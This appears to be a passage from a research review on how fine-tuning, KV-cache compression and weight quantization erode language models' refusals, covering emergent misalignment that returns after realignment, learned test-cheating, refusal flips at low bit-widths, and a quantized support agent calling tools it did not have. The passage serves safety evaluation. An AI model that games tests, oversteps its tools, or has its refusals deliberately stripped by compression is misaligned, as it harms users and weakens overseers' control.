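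Learning to cheat also did not always lead to broader misbehaviour. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to. A monitor that counts only cheating would not show whether a model's misbehaviour had spread beyond it.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that a model could learn to cheat when 1% of its fine-tuning examples involved cheating, and could return to cheating during later reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the reinforcement learning also spread the cheating to other kinds of task.

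### Whether the damage leaves a trace

If good training fully restored a model's earlier state, the model would respond to the next round of bad data as it had to the first. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested this more directly than Rao and colleagues did. They trained small models on misaligned answers, then harmless ones, then misaligned ones again. The harmless data reduced misalignment within a few steps. For a fair comparison, they began the third stage once the misalignment rate was close to its original level.

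The models became misaligned faster when the first stage had been longer, even though they started the third stage with similar scores. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to be safe, or to write with positive or negative sentiment. The first stage had therefore changed the models in ways that the misalignment rate did not measure.

The model may have kept a general readiness to misbehave, or only a memory of the training material. It is unclear which, because the third stage used the same kind of data as the first. Misaligning the model again with bad advice on a new subject would help to distinguish the two.

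Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But with the coding instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned (about ten of 2,400), compared with 0% for the original model. These were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests and to handle them safely, for five rounds. Both kinds of training became less effective with each round, leaving the model somewhat less unsafe after harmful training and somewhat less safe after safety training. Its general abilities also declined modestly. The experiment trained the model directly on harmful requests, so emergent misalignment might follow a different course.

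Rao and colleagues' corrected runs are consistent with this, but they show only that a realigned model can become misaligned again, not whether it does so in fewer steps than the first time. The best evidence for hysteresis is therefore the faster relapse in the matched comparison. An operator who finds emergent misalignment and still has the earlier weights should reload them, because further training may hide the behaviour without removing everything that caused it.

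## Compressing the model's working memory during use

An operator can weaken a model's refusals without changing its weights. As a language model processes and generates text, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token (word or word fragment) so far. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value holds the information they take from it. These lists form the *key-value cache*, which saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token.

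The cache grows with every token of every conversation. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model handling 64 conversations of about 33,000 tokens each, the cache needs about 512 gigabytes, roughly eight times as much as the weights. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues say in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that the cache often takes up most of the GPU memory in very long conversations. Storing it at 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size, so the same hardware can serve more users or longer conversations.

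Rounding the cache changes what the model computes from the earlier text, including the user's request and any safety instructions, so it can move a refusal margin much as rounding the weights can. The damage is easy to undo because the weights are intact, and a new conversation with a full-precision cache is unaffected. But an operator who tests the model with a full-precision cache and then deploys it with a compressed one has not tested the configuration that users will get.

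### What happened to eleven models

Xu and colleagues rounded the caches of eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and left the weights at 16 bits. They used 1,894 prompts from five sets. Two were public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (320), and a third was their own set of 63. XSTest (450) mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe, and IFEval (541) tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. Their main measure was

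ConditionalFlip = (prompts refused at 16 bits but answered with the compressed cache) / (prompts refused at 16 bits)

The models always took their top-scoring word, and another language model judged the replies. These are the flip rates on AdvBench:

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
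| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Yi 1.5, 9B | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Mixtral, 47B | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Mistral, 7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |

Gemma kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits and lost nearly all of them at 2. The smaller Qwen model failed under much milder compression. On 18 direct harmful requests from the researchers' own set, it lost none of its refusals at 8 bits, five at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits. The larger Qwen model didn't fail until 2 bits, so an operator can't infer a safe setting from the model's family. Xu and colleagues conclude that no single bit-width is safe for every model, and the table supports this conclusion for widths below 8 bits.

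### A loss that perplexity does not show

Operators often check a compressed model by its perplexity. At 4 bits, Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3%, from 5.22 to 5.37, while 15.2% of its refusals flipped. Xu and colleagues use this as their main example of safety failing silently.

However, Mistral's overall refusal rate fell only slightly, from 63.1% to 61.9%. It stopped refusing 50 prompts it had refused before and started refusing 44 it had answered. ConditionalFlip counts only the first group. Mistral originally answered more than a third of these harmful requests, so many of its margins were probably close to zero, where noise flips decisions in both directions.

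Mixtral's gradual decline has the same explanation. Its flip rate rose from 3.2% at 8 bits to 11.4% at 3 bits, but its refusal rate, originally 72.7%, was 73.3% at 8 bits, 72.7% at 4 and 77.5% at 3. The refusal rate did not fall below its original level until 2 bits, where it collapsed to 6.5%.

Comparing perplexity with the refusal rate gives a different picture of how silent the failures were:

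| Model and cache | Perplexity relative to original | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 1.03× | 63.1% | 61.9% |
| Yi 9B, 4 bits | 1.03× | 91.9% | 88.5% |
| Yi 9B, 3 bits | 1.26× | 91.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 8B, 3 bits | 4.8× | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3 bits | 9.1× | 93.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemma 9B, 2 bits | 335× | 99.0% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 7B, 4 bits | 6,900× | 99.0% | 10.0% |

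Whenever a model lost half or more of its AdvBench refusals, its perplexity was at least nine times the original, so perplexity would have caught every one of those collapses. The paper describes DeepSeek's perplexity at 3 bits as nearly flat, which contradicts its own table. Yi is a better example of a hidden loss than Mistral because its refusals did become rarer, but at 4 bits the drop was only 3.4 points. Perplexity can also rise when a model still refuses harmful requests. Llama's rose almost fivefold at 3 bits, while the model refused slightly more harmful requests than before, though it also refused 30.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 7.6%.

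Some performance statistics were worse than perplexity at revealing the loss of refusals. One test used a common method of speeding up text generation, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one, here the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepts or rejects it. With Qwen's cache at 3 bits, refusals fell to zero, but the share of drafted text it accepted rose from 38.8% to 43.4% and the speed hardly changed.

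### What the collapsed models were writing

A perplexity thousands of times the original suggests that the model can barely produce language, so a "flip" need not mean fluent help with a crime. At 4 bits, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 97.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 4.8%, but only 10.0% of AdvBench's harmful ones. If the model had simply stopped refusing, it would not have refused more of the harmless requests. Either it could no longer distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, or the judge could not interpret its replies.

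Xu and colleagues found one clear case of the second problem, in which the judge counted garbled text as refusals. Rounding only Llama's keys to 3 bits flipped 18 refusals, while rounding both keys and values flipped eight. They examined 16 prompts that flipped only when the keys alone were rounded. Replies to these prompts were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters with only the keys rounded, but were mostly garbled and averaged 76 characters with both rounded. The same judging error may explain why Qwen's flip rate falls from 90.3% to about 80% as the cache is rounded even more coarsely.

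Human annotators checked 200 replies from four models and counted a reply as compliance only if it gave usable harmful help. By their labels, Qwen's flip rate at 4 bits was 90.5%, almost the same as the rate from the judge's labels. This is evidence that the flips were real, but such a high rate is hard to reconcile with a perplexity of about 45,000.

### Six bit-widths and the shape of the curve

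Xu and colleagues call these failures phase transitions, a term from physics for a sudden change of state, as when water freezes. They tested compression to 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits. For Gemma, all of the change happens between two neighbouring settings, so its transition width is less than one bit. The data don't show what happens between those two settings.

In the one case where they added a point between two settings, the drop turned into a slope. These are the shares of IFEval prompts that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had passed at 16 bits but then failed:

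| Cache | Newly failed |
| --- | --- |
| 8 bits | 23.1% |
| 7 bits | 59.6% |
| 6 bits | 77.4% |
| 4 bits | 78.5% |

Without the 7-bit result, this would look like a jump of 54 points. Xu and colleagues describe the fuller curve as steep but continuous. One behaviour can also weaken well before another. At 8 bits, the same model had lost only 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals.

Gemma's drop looks sharper than Qwen's. On the researchers' own prompts, the typical error in Gemma's cache grew only about 1.5-fold between 3 and 2 bits, so the choice of axis does not explain the sharp drop. Three bits give eight rounding levels and two bits give four, and a simulation could easily test seven, six or five levels as well.

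### An 8-bit cache in real serving software

Most of these experiments simulated the rounding, but Xu and colleagues also ran the smaller Qwen model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with 100 AdvBench prompts. Of 99 refusals, 30 flipped (30.3%) with a cache format called E5M2 and seven flipped (7.1%) with another called E4M3. Simulated 8-bit rounding had flipped only 0.2% of refusals.

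All three use 8 bits but divide them differently. According to *quantized kv cache*, a documentation page for the rival program SGLang, E5M2 uses five bits for the size of a number and two for its digits, which gives it a wide range but low precision. E4M3 uses four bits for size and three for digits. An operator who reads "8-bit" on a settings page therefore doesn't know how much rounding to expect.

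The higher figure applies to the coarser format. Kübler and colleagues used E4M3 throughout their own tests of vLLM. Calibration may matter as well. By default, vLLM multiplies the cache by a fixed scale of 1.0, but its *quantized kvcache* documentation recommends estimating the scales from a dataset. Xu and colleagues do not mention calibrating, so with calibration, fewer than seven of the 99 refusals might have flipped. Because the sample is small, the true rate for E4M3 could be anywhere from 3.5% to 13.9%.

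### How a few large numbers crush the small ones

Each position in a key or value list is a *channel*. A few channels have much larger values than the rest, and Xu and colleagues argue that these outliers determine which models fail. The simplest kind of rounding uses one step size for all the channels in a layer, and that step has to be large enough to cover the channel with the largest values.

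Suppose channel A takes values from −56 to 56, while channels B and C stay between −1 and 1. Four bits allow 15 evenly spaced levels centred on zero, so the shared step is 8. If each channel had its own step, B's and C's would be 1/7.

| Channel | Original value | Shared step | Own step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45 | 48 | 48 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.57 |
| C | −0.3 | 0 | −0.29 |

When the channels share a step size, the information in B and C is lost. Giving each channel its own step size will restore refusal if it depends on B and C, but will make no difference if it depends on A. The main experiments gave each token its own step size, but the channels within a token still shared it, so outliers could cause the same loss.

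*Per-Channel Reduction* (PCR) measures how much separate steps help:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a step for each channel) / (flip rate with a shared step)

Xu and colleagues measure this at the critical layer, the one where rounding that layer's cache alone flips the most refusals. In the smaller Qwen model, this is the first layer. Separate steps cut its flip rate from 68.8% to 31.2% on the researchers' own prompts, a PCR of 54.5%. In Gemma, the critical layer's flip rate fell from 5.4% to zero, a PCR of 100%.

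They distinguish three ways of failing:

- In *outlier-crushes-safety*, refusal depends on small channels such as B and C, and PCR is above 70%. The remedy is a separate step for every group of 64 channels, which adds about 3% to the cache.
- In *outlier-as-safety*, refusal depends on large channels such as A, and PCR is below 30%. The remedy is to keep the critical layers at 16 bits.
- In *multi-layer dilution*, rounding does some damage in many layers, so repairing one of them is not enough. The remedy combines the other two.

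None of the eleven models had a PCR below 30% in the main results. The lowest was 50%, so there is little evidence for the second category.

### How well the diagnosis works

The full procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time, and the conference version by Xu and colleagues presents it as a 35-minute audit. PCR itself needs only 20 prompts, although finding the critical layer takes at least 50. The repairs reduced flips in all nine of the main models, including these:

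| Model and cache | Repair | Flips before | Flips after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B, 4 bits | First 2 of 28 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 9B, 2 bits | Groups of 64 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3 bits | Groups of 64 | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi 3.5, 3 bits | First 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | Groups of 64 | 15.2% | 7.3% |

The best repairs removed about 97% of the flips. Protecting two layers saved nearly all of Qwen's refusals, while protecting two layers chosen by how much attention they received saved almost none, which is strong evidence that the location of the damage matters.

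The claim that PCR picks the right repair is weaker. Qwen's PCR was estimated at 70.6% from 20 prompts and 74.2% from all of AdvBench. Both figures fall in the range where the procedure prescribes groups of 64, but that repair left 88.2% of Qwen's refusals flipped. The researchers chose the successful repair using the 54.5% from their own 63-prompt set. Yi's PCR of 50% fell in the same middle range as that 54.5%, yet Yi got groups of 64. Random sets of 20 AdvBench prompts gave Qwen a PCR from 54% to 90%. The paper now advises using more prompts when such a range crosses a boundary, but in this case more prompts would have made the wrong repair look more certain.

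A test on OLMo 2, which was not used to develop the method, went better. OLMo 2 had a PCR of 100%, for which the method prescribes groups of 64. Using them cut flips from 58.0% to zero on 200 AdvBench prompts. Twenty prompts were again too few, because none of them flipped.

Some repairs also need more memory than the paper reports. The 7% overhead it gives for Qwen is the share of layers kept at 16 bits. Those two layers take four times the space they would at 4 bits, so the whole cache grows by 21%. For Phi, the repair triples the cache, to an average of about 9 bits per number. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller, and it flipped only 0.6% of Phi's refusals.

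An easier measure is to give the model a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests. This cut Mistral's flips at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6% and DeepSeek's at 3 bits from 51.6% to 11.1%, as the margin account would predict if the instruction widened the original margins. But at 2 bits, the instruction made four of the nine models worse.

### Why noise cannot account for the collapse

Symmetric noise on a fixed margin flips at most half of all refusals, yet several of these models lost more than 90%. A proposition about margins in the paper's appendix does not explain these losses. It treats rounding error as bell-shaped noise with a mean of zero, and is therefore subject to the same limit. For heavy noise, it guarantees a flip rate of at least p/4, where p is the share of margins below a chosen size, so the guaranteed minimum is never above 25%.

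It also doesn't explain a sharp collapse. Xu and colleagues attribute sharp collapses to similar margins, but similar margins produce one only if something lowers them all. Even with identical margins, noise has to grow about 13-fold to raise the flip rate from 5% to 45%, whereas Gemma's error grew 1.5-fold. If each bit removed doubles the noise, 13-fold growth requires removing nearly four bits.

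The crushed channels suggest a better explanation. In the example above, rounding always turns B and C into zero. If those channels carry the signal to refuse, the model loses that signal on every harmful prompt, so the error consistently pushes it away from refusing rather than acting as random noise. A second possibility is that the model breaks down so badly that it can also produce outputs that neither refuse nor comply, which makes a coherent refusal unlikely.

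Xu and colleagues measured the rounding error along the direction associated with refusal and found 8.2 times as much in Qwen as in Mistral. But Qwen's total error was also 4.5 times as large, and they reported only the size of the error, not its sign. Averaging the signed change in the refusal margin over many prompts would show whether rounding consistently pushes the model towards compliance.

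### Deleting parts of the cache

Some operators delete cache entries instead of rounding them. The model then loses parts of the earlier text altogether, and *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that it may stop following some instructions while still following others.

Deletion can also make refusal look weaker than it is. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, kept only 30% of the cache of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, after about 2,000 tokens of filler text. The refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by phrase matching, but was 99.0% before and 99.5% after when measured by a trained classifier. Human annotators agreed with the classifier in 53 of the 56 disputed cases, because the model was still declining, but in words that the phrase list did not contain.

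For a Llama model, the phrase-matching score fell from 96% to 39%, while the classifier score stayed at 100%. The effect depended on the length of the filler, with no change without filler and a three-point drop after 512 tokens. In Xu and colleagues' rounding experiments, by contrast, up to 8,192 tokens of filler did not systematically increase the damage.

But deletion is sometimes harmful. On the official HarmBench prompts, the classifier also recorded a drop from 97.0% to 92.5%. An operator who sees refusals fall after compressing the cache should therefore read some of the replies before deciding whether the model or the judge has failed.

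## Rounding the weights to fewer bits

Compressing the cache doesn't change a model's weights, but many people run copies whose weights someone has already rounded. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original, so it can fit on a laptop or phone. Whoever made the copy has often checked only its capabilities. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such copies still refuse harmful requests. One found that some copies lose most of their refusals, and the other found smaller shifts, toward both more and less refusal.

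### How the formats work

Most formats split the weights into small blocks, store a step size for each block, and store each weight as a whole number of those steps. GGUF, the file format of the popular program llama.cpp, offers levels from Q8_0, at about 8 bits per weight, down to Q2_K, at about 2. Kurt (2026) explains in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* that the levels with a K in their names group the blocks into sets of 256 weights. S, M and L mark small, medium and large versions of the same level.

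AWQ and GPTQ usually store 4 bits per weight and use sample text to decide how to round. AWQ finds the weights that multiply the largest inputs and scales them up before rounding. If the step is 0.1, plain rounding turns a weight of 0.24 into 0.2. AWQ might double the weight to 0.48, store 0.5 and halve the matching input, which has the same effect as a weight of 0.25. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a 6.7-billion-parameter model was rounded to 3 bits, plain rounding raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54, while AWQ raised it only to 11.39. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. Both methods try to preserve what the model computes on the sample text. If that text contains no harmful requests, neither method specifically protects refusal.

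### Builds that keep their quality and lose refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) studied 51 builds of six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. A build is one model in one format. Kadadekar compared the 45 compressed builds with the other six. A build counts as a *hidden danger* if its quality score, which measures how closely the model's text matches reference answers, falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10.

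| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusal rate (points) | Hidden dangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

In the GGUF builds, refusal rates barely changed down to Q4_K_M. Kadadekar still treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level worth considering, because one of the six Q4_K_M builds failed the wider set of safety checks. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden dangers, meaning their refusal rates fell, by 12 to 68 points, while their quality held up. Two more, both of a small Qwen model, lost quality as well, so an ordinary quality test would have caught them.

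The most extreme case is a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, whose refusal rate fell by 68.2 points with GPTQ while its quality score rose by 8.5. Rounding does not normally improve a model that much, so something else may have changed too. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in two others. If those programs wrapped the prompts differently, that could have changed both quality and refusal independently of rounding. A full-precision run in each program would show how much of the loss comes from the quantization format.

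The choice of measure matters less, at least for the worst builds. The losses of 12 to 68 points appear to come from phrase matching, but the language-model judge used for the table also found losses of more than 50 points. The hidden danger at Q3_K_S is more doubtful. One measure showed a loss of 13.6 points there, but the judge found no change above 8.2 points. Kadadekar reports that relabelling by a second judge changed none of the classifications, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.2-point figure.

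Kadadekar also argues that the link between quality and safety differs from model to model. For each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. With six models, this is close to what chance would produce. If each model's direction were a coin toss, about 35 of the 36 pairings would split this way. The result doesn't show that model families differ. It does support the advice not to use quality as a stand-in for safety, although the hidden dangers are better evidence for that advice.

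### Looking for dangerous builds without a full safety test

Kadadekar tried four internal measurements on the AWQ and GPTQ builds to see whether any would pick out the dangerous ones:

- The uncertainty in the model's first word changed by similar amounts in dangerous and other builds.
- The direction associated with refusal hardly moved in any build, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97.
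- Changes in the model's confidence showed almost no relation to danger.
- Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was as true of safe builds as of dangerous ones.

With eleven compressed builds, these tests could have detected only large differences, but they show that a nearly unchanged refusal direction does not guarantee that the model still refuses.

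A screen based on the wording of refusals did better. In dangerous builds, refusals tended to be longer and to replace the stock openings with a wider variety of new ones. The *Refusal Template Stability Index* (RTSI) combines the changes from the original model in four measures: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly refusals are spread across openings, and average length.

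RTSI = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄

Each c is the size of one change, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each w reflects how strongly that change was associated with a loss of refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ version of the small Llama model scored 0.43. The share of its refusals that used the most common opening had fallen by about 34 percentage points, and its average refusal was 68 tokens longer.

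RTSI put 23 of the 45 compressed builds in the low-risk group and flagged the other 22 for a full safety test. The flagged builds included all nine hidden dangers and a Mistral build that narrowly missed counting as one because its quality fell slightly too far. But Kadadekar calibrated RTSI on the same 45 builds. Refitting RTSI's weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result, though the four features and the cut-offs still came from the full set.

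Testing every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build is a much simpler rule that would have worked almost as well here. It would also catch all ten, but would mean testing 23 builds instead of 22. Like RTSI, this rule fits the known results and so may not hold elsewhere, but it needs no replies from the model. RTSI needs the model's replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those can count the refusals directly.

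### Shifts in both directions

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and chose the main tests before collecting the data for them. In the *free start*, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and began its own reply. In the *forced start*, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and measured how often the model continued with harmful content.

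The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B was harder to jailbreak than the original. It complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, a drop of 10.3 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. With a forced start, the compliance rate did not change. Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% with a forced start and showed no clear change with a free start. Kaya's own blind labels gave a larger rise of 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B, but with a margin of error of more than 13 points either way. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

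The rounded Llama also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it had not simply become safer. It treated plain harmless requests much as before. Kaya did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Small tests could easily have misled an operator. On an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the rise was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

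Other research also finds that the direction of change varies. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen3-4B on 300 harmful requests. The original fulfilled 14.7% of them, an AWQ copy 11.0% and a copy in another 4-bit format 19.0%. The eight-point gap between the two copies is less likely to be due to chance than either copy's difference from the original. In a smaller Qwen model, 4-bit rounding raised the rate from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%. Much of the increase in fulfilled requests may therefore reflect broken language instead of greater willingness to help. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) reports that neither model size nor rounding method is enough to determine the direction of change in social bias.

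### What an 8-bit copy changes

Kaya used an 8-bit copy as a comparison to see how much the labels change when rounding has almost no effect on the model overall. The copy predicted text almost exactly as well as the original, but with a forced start, only 7% to 35% of its replies matched the original's word for word. The judge's label changed for 9.6% of prompts in Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% in Llama and 3.0% in Qwen3-4B, but the overall rates moved by at most 1.2 percentage points.

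Kaya separates these two quantities. If b prompts change from harmful to safe, c change from safe to harmful, and there are n prompts in total,

shift = (c − b) / n

churn = (b + c) / n

For the 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B, about 29 of the 562 replies became harmful and 25 became safe. So 9.6% of replies changed (the churn), but the harmful share rose by only 0.7 points. The flip rate from the cache experiments would include only the 29 that became harmful. For the 4-bit Llama with a free start, 54 prompts changed to safe and 13 to harmful, which is a real shift toward safe replies.

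Churn can be high even without rounding. When Kaya added some randomness to the original models' word selection, two runs of the same model differed on 15% to 19% of the prompts. An operator who finds a few prompts that a compressed model newly answers should therefore also count the prompts it newly refuses.

### Separating the rounding error from its size

A 4-bit copy differs from its original by a fixed set of small errors, one for each weight. Kaya asked whether any disturbance of that size would move the model the same way, or whether the shift depends on the particular errors. Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error. Kaya built full-precision models with these changes:

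- *Shuffled error* keeps the same error values but rearranges them within each group of 64 weights.
- *Gaussian error* replaces them with random noise of the same overall size.
- *Mirror image* reverses every error, giving W − E.
- *Scaled error* uses half or twice the real error, giving W + ½E or W + 2E.

These are the resulting shifts, in percentage points:

| Change to the weights | Llama, free start | Qwen2.5, forced start |
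| --- | --- | --- |
| Real 4-bit copy | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Shuffled, three versions | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 |
| Mirror image | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Half the error | −5.8 | +2.7 |
| Twice the error | −17.8 | +10.7 |

The random versions average −1.1 points for Llama and +0.4 for Qwen, both close to zero. The shift from the real error grows almost in proportion to the error's size. The error's mirror image seems to reverse the shift, although neither mirror result is significant by itself. Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error, not each model's usual response to a disturbance.

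This is good evidence that Llama does not refuse more whenever something disturbs its weights, but weaker evidence that rounding error differs in kind from random noise. Individual random versions moved Llama by as much as 7 points, just as a single random direction can push every margin the same way in the basin experiments. Llama's six random results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real copy is less than two standard deviations from their average, compared with nearly three for Qwen. The effect of rounding may have been an unusually large example of what random errors can produce. Kaya did not scale any of the random errors, and if scaled, they might have produced lines as straight as the real one.

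The straight lines are consistent with the margin account. Llama originally complied with 45% of these prompts, so its margins must lie on both sides of zero. Under the bell-curve formula, its drop to 34.8% corresponds to shifting every margin towards refusal by about a quarter of the margins' spread. Doubling the error roughly doubles the shift. Although the model's response to jailbreaks changes gradually, its response to ordinary harmful requests, which it refuses far more often, could still change abruptly.

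Applying half the real rounding error raised Llama's perplexity by only about 0.5%, but compliance fell by 5.8 points. A perplexity check would probably have missed the drop in compliance. Kaya also measured how far each build moved the model's activations along the refusal direction. The real errors moved them the expected way in both models, but so did some builds whose behaviour stayed the same.

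### An agent whose score did not change

In the 8-bit copies, the overall rate stayed steady because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* describes a model, Gemma-4-31B, whose overall score stayed steady even though it made many more mistakes. It acted as a telephone company's support agent, calling software tools to solve a simulated customer's problem. Each version handled 456 conversations.

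The original model scored 66.7% and the 4-bit version 65.4%, which is not a significant difference. But the agent's calls to tools it did not have rose from 649 to 1,646, or from 19.5% to 38.3% of all its tool calls. Nearly all of these calls were to real tools on the customer's phone. The agent was trying to operate the phone itself instead of asking the customer to do it.

The score stayed flat mainly because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation. After at least one failure, both versions still solved the problem 55% of the time. The researchers went back through the logs and counted a conversation as a success only if it stayed within a stricter limit:

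| Failed calls allowed | Original's lead over the 4-bit version |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 16.7 points |

Whether the damage matters therefore depends on what happens after a failed call. A failed call may delay a support chat by a few seconds, but it could end the task in a system that blocks the agent after two errors. The results for stricter limits are projections from conversations that ran under the ten-error limit, so a new run could differ somewhat.

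At 8 bits, the share of wrong calls was 17.0%, slightly below the original's. All of the rise therefore came between 8 and 4 bits, but the study had no build in between, so it is unknown whether the rise was gradual or abrupt. Only one other of the study's ten combinations of model and task showed a significant rise, from 0.26% to 1.21%.

The results also weaken the idea that a model's original failure rate predicts how much compression will harm it. Another Gemma model started with almost the same rate of wrong calls, 19.3%, and reached only 23.1%. Within Gemma-4-31B, the rate rose by about 18 points both on tasks where it had been low and on tasks where it had been high. A low original rate usually went with little damage, though, so it may still be mildly reassuring.

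A simple fix was to reject each invalid call and ask the agent to correct it. This cut the rate of wrong calls at 4 bits from 38.3% to 2.9% and raised the score to 71.3%.

### Why the number of bits is a poor measure of the dose

Unlike successive checkpoints in a fine-tuning run, a model's 8-bit and 4-bit copies are not stages of one process. Each copy has its own rounding errors, which can differ greatly even between copies with the same number of bits. In Kaya's models, the errors from GPTQ and plain rounding had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction.

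The stated number of bits is also imprecise, as Ferrara's measurements showed. Plain 4-bit rounding uses 4.5 bits per weight in groups of 64 and 5 bits in groups of 32, because each group also stores a step size and an offset. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits, but Kaya measured it at 5.0 in these smaller models. Scores also differ between versions of the same nominal 3-bit level. Kurt's Llama 3.1 model scored 68.3% on school maths problems at Q3_K_S, 73.2% at Q3_K_M and 74.1% at Q3_K_L.

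Kaya's results show how little the bit count says about refusal:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5, forced start | Llama, free start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MXFP4, another 4-bit format | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Plain rounding | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The extra half-bit does not explain why Q4_K_M left Qwen unchanged, because plain rounding in groups of 32 also uses 5 bits and still raised harmful replies by 4.1 points. Ranking the builds by perplexity does not match their ranking by harmful replies either. MXFP4 raised Qwen's perplexity by about 30%, twice as much as plain rounding did, but did not significantly change its harmful replies.

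Kadadekar and Kaya both found little change at Q4_K_M, but their results for other formats differ. Both tested Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's experiments, the model's refusal rate fell by 22.7 points with AWQ and 20.9 with GPTQ. In Kaya's, AWQ made no clear difference, and the GPTQ copy complied with fewer jailbreaks. The disagreement could come from the software used to make the builds, the prompts or the scoring, all of which differed between the studies. The results don't support a general claim that AWQ removes refusals, so an operator needs to test the exact file in the software that will run it.

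A sequence of GGUF levels looks more like a single dose, but it can still mislead. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three Polish-language models on 67 tasks, most of which required calls to software tools. These are the pass rates of two of them:

| Level | 11-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q8_0 | 81% | 45% |
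| Q6_K | 84% | 46% |
| Q5_K_M | 75% | 52% |
| Q4_K_M | 54% | 51% |
| Q3_K_M | 72% | 46% |
| Q2_K | 4% | 15% |

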